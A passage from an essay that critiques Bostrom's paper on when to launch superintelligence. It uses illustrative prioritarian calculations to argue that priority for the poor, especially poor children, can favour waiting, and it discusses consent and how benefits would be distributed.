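One appendix does use the same formula as the Atkinson curve, with γ between 0.15 and 0.35, but to describe how much a person values extra years of their own life when the thousandth year matters less to them than the fiftieth. Bostrom finds that valuing later years less makes people more cautious and favours a later launch. In the simplest model, the middle value of 0.26 would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93% (illustrative arithmetic). A prioritarian curve bends the same way, so it isn't obvious that priority for the worse off should favour speed.

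### Testing the claim

We can test this with two 25-year-olds. The poor one has 4 units of well-being a year and would live to 65, while the rich one has 8 units a year and would live to 75. A failed launch kills them both now. The table shows the highest risk at which launching is still worthwhile for each person under the ex post rule. The arithmetic is illustrative.

| Who, and what success brings | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
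|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person, 1,400 more years at 8 units | 98.6% | 80% | 38% |
| Rich person, 1,400 more years at 8 units | 96.4% | 73% | 32% |
| Poor person, the usual 40 years but at 8 units | 50% | 33% | 19% |
| Poor person, 20 extra years at 4 units | 33% | 22% | 13% |

At γ = 1, for example, the poor person's lifetime total is 100 if they die now, 260 without a launch and 11,300 after a successful one. Compared with dying now, living out a normal life is worth ln(260/100), or 0.96, and a successful launch is worth ln(11,300/100), or 4.73. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 0.96/4.73, or 80%.

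Bostrom is right that the poor person can accept more risk than the rich one, and this holds at all three values of γ. The difference is clearest in the third row, where superintelligence ends poverty without lengthening anyone's life. Under the unweighted sum, the poor person could then accept a risk of up to 50%, while the rich person would gain nothing and should accept no risk.

But priority also lowers the acceptable risk for each poor person. A failed launch takes away the years from age 25 to 65, which would go to someone who has lived only 25 years. Most of the 1,400 years would go to someone who had already lived longer than anyone alive today, and prioritarians give those years much less weight. When γ is 2, the curve has an upper limit, so even an endless happy life couldn't justify a 39% risk to the poor person. Some people will find that far too cautious, which is a fair objection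 to such a high γ.

### One decision for everyone

A launch would affect the rich and the poor together, so we also need to combine their interests. Priority then gives more weight to the poor person, who can accept more risk, and also to the ordinary years that both people could lose. Bostrom's argument covers only the first effect.

Only the first effect occurs under the ex ante rule, which applies g to each person's expected lifetime well-being. The next table gives the highest acceptable risk for the two people as a group, again with illustrative numbers.

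| Rule | Both get 1,400 years at 8 units | Poverty ends but nobody lives longer |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 97.5% | 22% |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 97.8% | 30% |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 77% | 19% |

So Bostrom's claim holds under the ex ante rule and fails in both cases under the ex post rule. It can hold under the ex post rule in other cases: if there are ten rich people for every poor one and success only ends poverty, the acceptable risk is 3.7% under the unweighted sum and 3.9% under the ex post rule. This very small increase depends on most people having nothing to gain.

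Defenders of the ex ante rule can fairly reply that, at γ = 1, the ex post rule rejects the launch at a risk of 90%, even though both people can expect far more well-being with it. It seems odd to refuse, on behalf of the poor, a gamble that gives every one of them better prospects.

The reply is weaker if people are themselves cautious about such gambles. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. For people like that, a gamble that increases their expected years of life can still be worse than not gambling. But their caution would have to be much stronger than the middle value in Bostrom's appendix to lower the limit to 77%, so the two rules still conflict.

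### Most of the extreme poor are young

Bostrom's case for developing AI quickly rests largely on the old and the sick, but nearly half of people in extreme poverty are under 15. Small children have the most to lose under the ex post rule, because a catastrophe would leave them with such short lives.

In the next table, success brings 1,400 more years at 8 units a year, and everyone would otherwise live to 65 at 4 units a year. Each lifetime total includes the usual fixed credit of five poor years. The last row uses the same rough spread of ages as the earlier estimate of deaths in an extinction. All figures are illustrative.

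| Poor people of this age | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| 25 | 99% | 81% | 42% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |
| All ages together | 99% | 77% | 25% |

Age affects the acceptable risk much more than poverty does. At γ = 2, launching is worth a risk of up to 93% for a 60-year-old but only 10% for a 2-year-old.

The same thing happens when the choice is between launching now and later. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a launch in ten years has a 30% chance. A poor 25-year-old gains from the delay, because the odds improve and they will still be alive. A poor 60-year-old who would die at 65 loses from it, because they would die before the launch. Under the unweighted sum, it takes the gains of 2.4 such 25-year-olds to outweigh one 60-year-old's loss. At γ = 1 it takes 1.8, and at γ = 2 a single 25-year-old's gain is larger than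 the 60-year-old's loss. These figures are illustrative and leave out the credit.

In this example, priority for the worse off is therefore a reason to wait, the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion. The old have reason to hurry, but the worst outcome for anyone is to die young in a catastrophe, and ex post prioritarians care most about avoiding that.

### Would the benefits reach the poor?

So far, we have assumed that everyone gets the 1,400 years. smith sfu ca, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asks what justifies this assumption, since Bostrom's calculations give everyone a longer life even though his paper has a section on distribution. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

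Whether the benefits of a successful launch reach the poor matters a great deal for the prioritarian argument. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that they reach the poor 25-year-old, whose life otherwise goes on as before. In this illustrative calculation, the highest risk worth accepting for their sake falls from 98.6% to 87% under the unweighted sum, and from 80% to 28% at γ = 1. If the benefits never reach them, no risk is worth accepting for their sake.

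Life-extending treatments may be slow to reach the poor. Many poor children still don't get vaccines or bed nets that cost a few dollars, although rich countries could easily pay for them. Bostrom points out that even when a treatment works, trials take time, and reaching enough people to affect global death rates takes longer still. He is writing about medical advances before superintelligence, but poor countries would face similar delays if companies or governments controlled access to life-extending treatments.

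An optimist can answer that superintelligence would make medicine and most goods so cheap that sharing them would cost the rich almost nothing, so even a little generosity might be enough. This is possible, but it depends on who controls the AI systems and what those people want. People with that much power could also keep others in servitude, which might be worse than death. Bostrom's models don't include this outcome, which would lower the acceptable risk for everyone exposed to it.

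The harms could be unequal too. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of failure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could have very long lives. A critic of the paper objected that, on that reading, the simplest model treats this the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone.

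Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons against killing people by lottery that don't apply to letting technology progress, and that some people care about how unequal the results would be.

Prioritarians can't use the last point, because the two bargains are equally good under both of their rules if everyone has the same chance of dying. They do care who dies, but moderate priority isn't enough to protect a poor person when the gain to a rich person is this large. If a launch would certainly kill the poor 25-year-old and give the rich one 1,400 more years, the ex post total would still go up unless γ is above about 1.4 (illustrative arithmetic). Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs either a high γ or a separate rule against sacrificing some people for others.

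### A safer way to gain years

The poor person is willing to gamble because their prospects without superintelligence are bad, so improving those prospects would reduce the risk worth taking. In an illustrative calculation with γ = 1, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 80% to 66% if the poor 25-year-old could expect to live to 75 with 8 units a year, as the rich one does.

Bostrom makes the related point that if medicine were going to cut death rates sharply without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence to become safe. He is thinking of breakthroughs against ageing, which he considers more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. But for people in extreme poverty, existing medicines and better incomes would achieve much of the possible reduction in death rates without any breakthrough. Anyone who wants to hurry for the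 sake of the poor should explain why exposing them to a large risk of death would be better than paying for these first.

This answers the narrower claim that poverty is itself a reason to gamble, since we already know how to reduce poverty. It doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because no aid or health programme can give anyone 1,400 years of life, whereas the gamble offers the poor a chance of that if the figure is realistic and they would share in the benefit.

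### Who should decide?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for saying nothing about consent, an omission he calls elitist. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He is also alarmed that in some of Bostrom's cases, launching immediately is best even at a risk as high as 95%.

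Bostrom replied to similar criticism online by returning to the surgery example. He said that the patient makes the final decision, but working out the risks and benefits beforehand is still useful, and that the same is true of superintelligence, whoever ought to decide.

That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But the prioritarian argument is based on the interests of poor people, and nobody has asked them whether they want to take the risk. A gamble within the 98.6% limit would raise a person's expected well-being, but that person might still refuse it. Haggstrom's majority rule wouldn't fully protect the extreme poor either. They are about a tenth of humanity, so the other nine tenths could impose the gamble on them or deny it to them.

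### What people value besides their own years

Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Haggstrom expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would dismiss the question rather than name even 1%. He admits that a defender could say these people are confused about what they want, but he rejects overruling them as paternalistic when everyone might die as a result.

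Some evidence suggests that poor people reject trades of this kind. In the surveys in Ghana and Kenya, many respondents refused to give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers. But that question was about money, and respondents might answer differently if asked to accept a risk of death in exchange for a much longer life.

Bostrom suggests that people's concerns for their families may roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Under prioritarianism, he expects these concerns to favour a slightly later launch, because the old count as worse off and so what they want for the younger people they love gets extra weight.

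This leaves out people who care about the survival of humanity itself, or who want their children to have children. Bostrom accepts that many people have such wishes, but sets them aside for possible later work on future generations. These wishes could make a large difference, because someone alive today who would give up a few years of life for the sake of humanity's survival should accept less risk than the models suggest.

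Haggstrom sees these limits as a way of avoiding responsibility. In his view, Bostrom can argue for speed and then, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom does write in the paper that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving development into secret military projects. He has also said that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible moral view.

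Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept, so Bostrom's approach is legitimate. But in the abstract he writes, without that qualification, that prioritarian weighting "further shortens timelines". Under the ex post rule, and with so many of the poor still children, that claim needs a supporting model.
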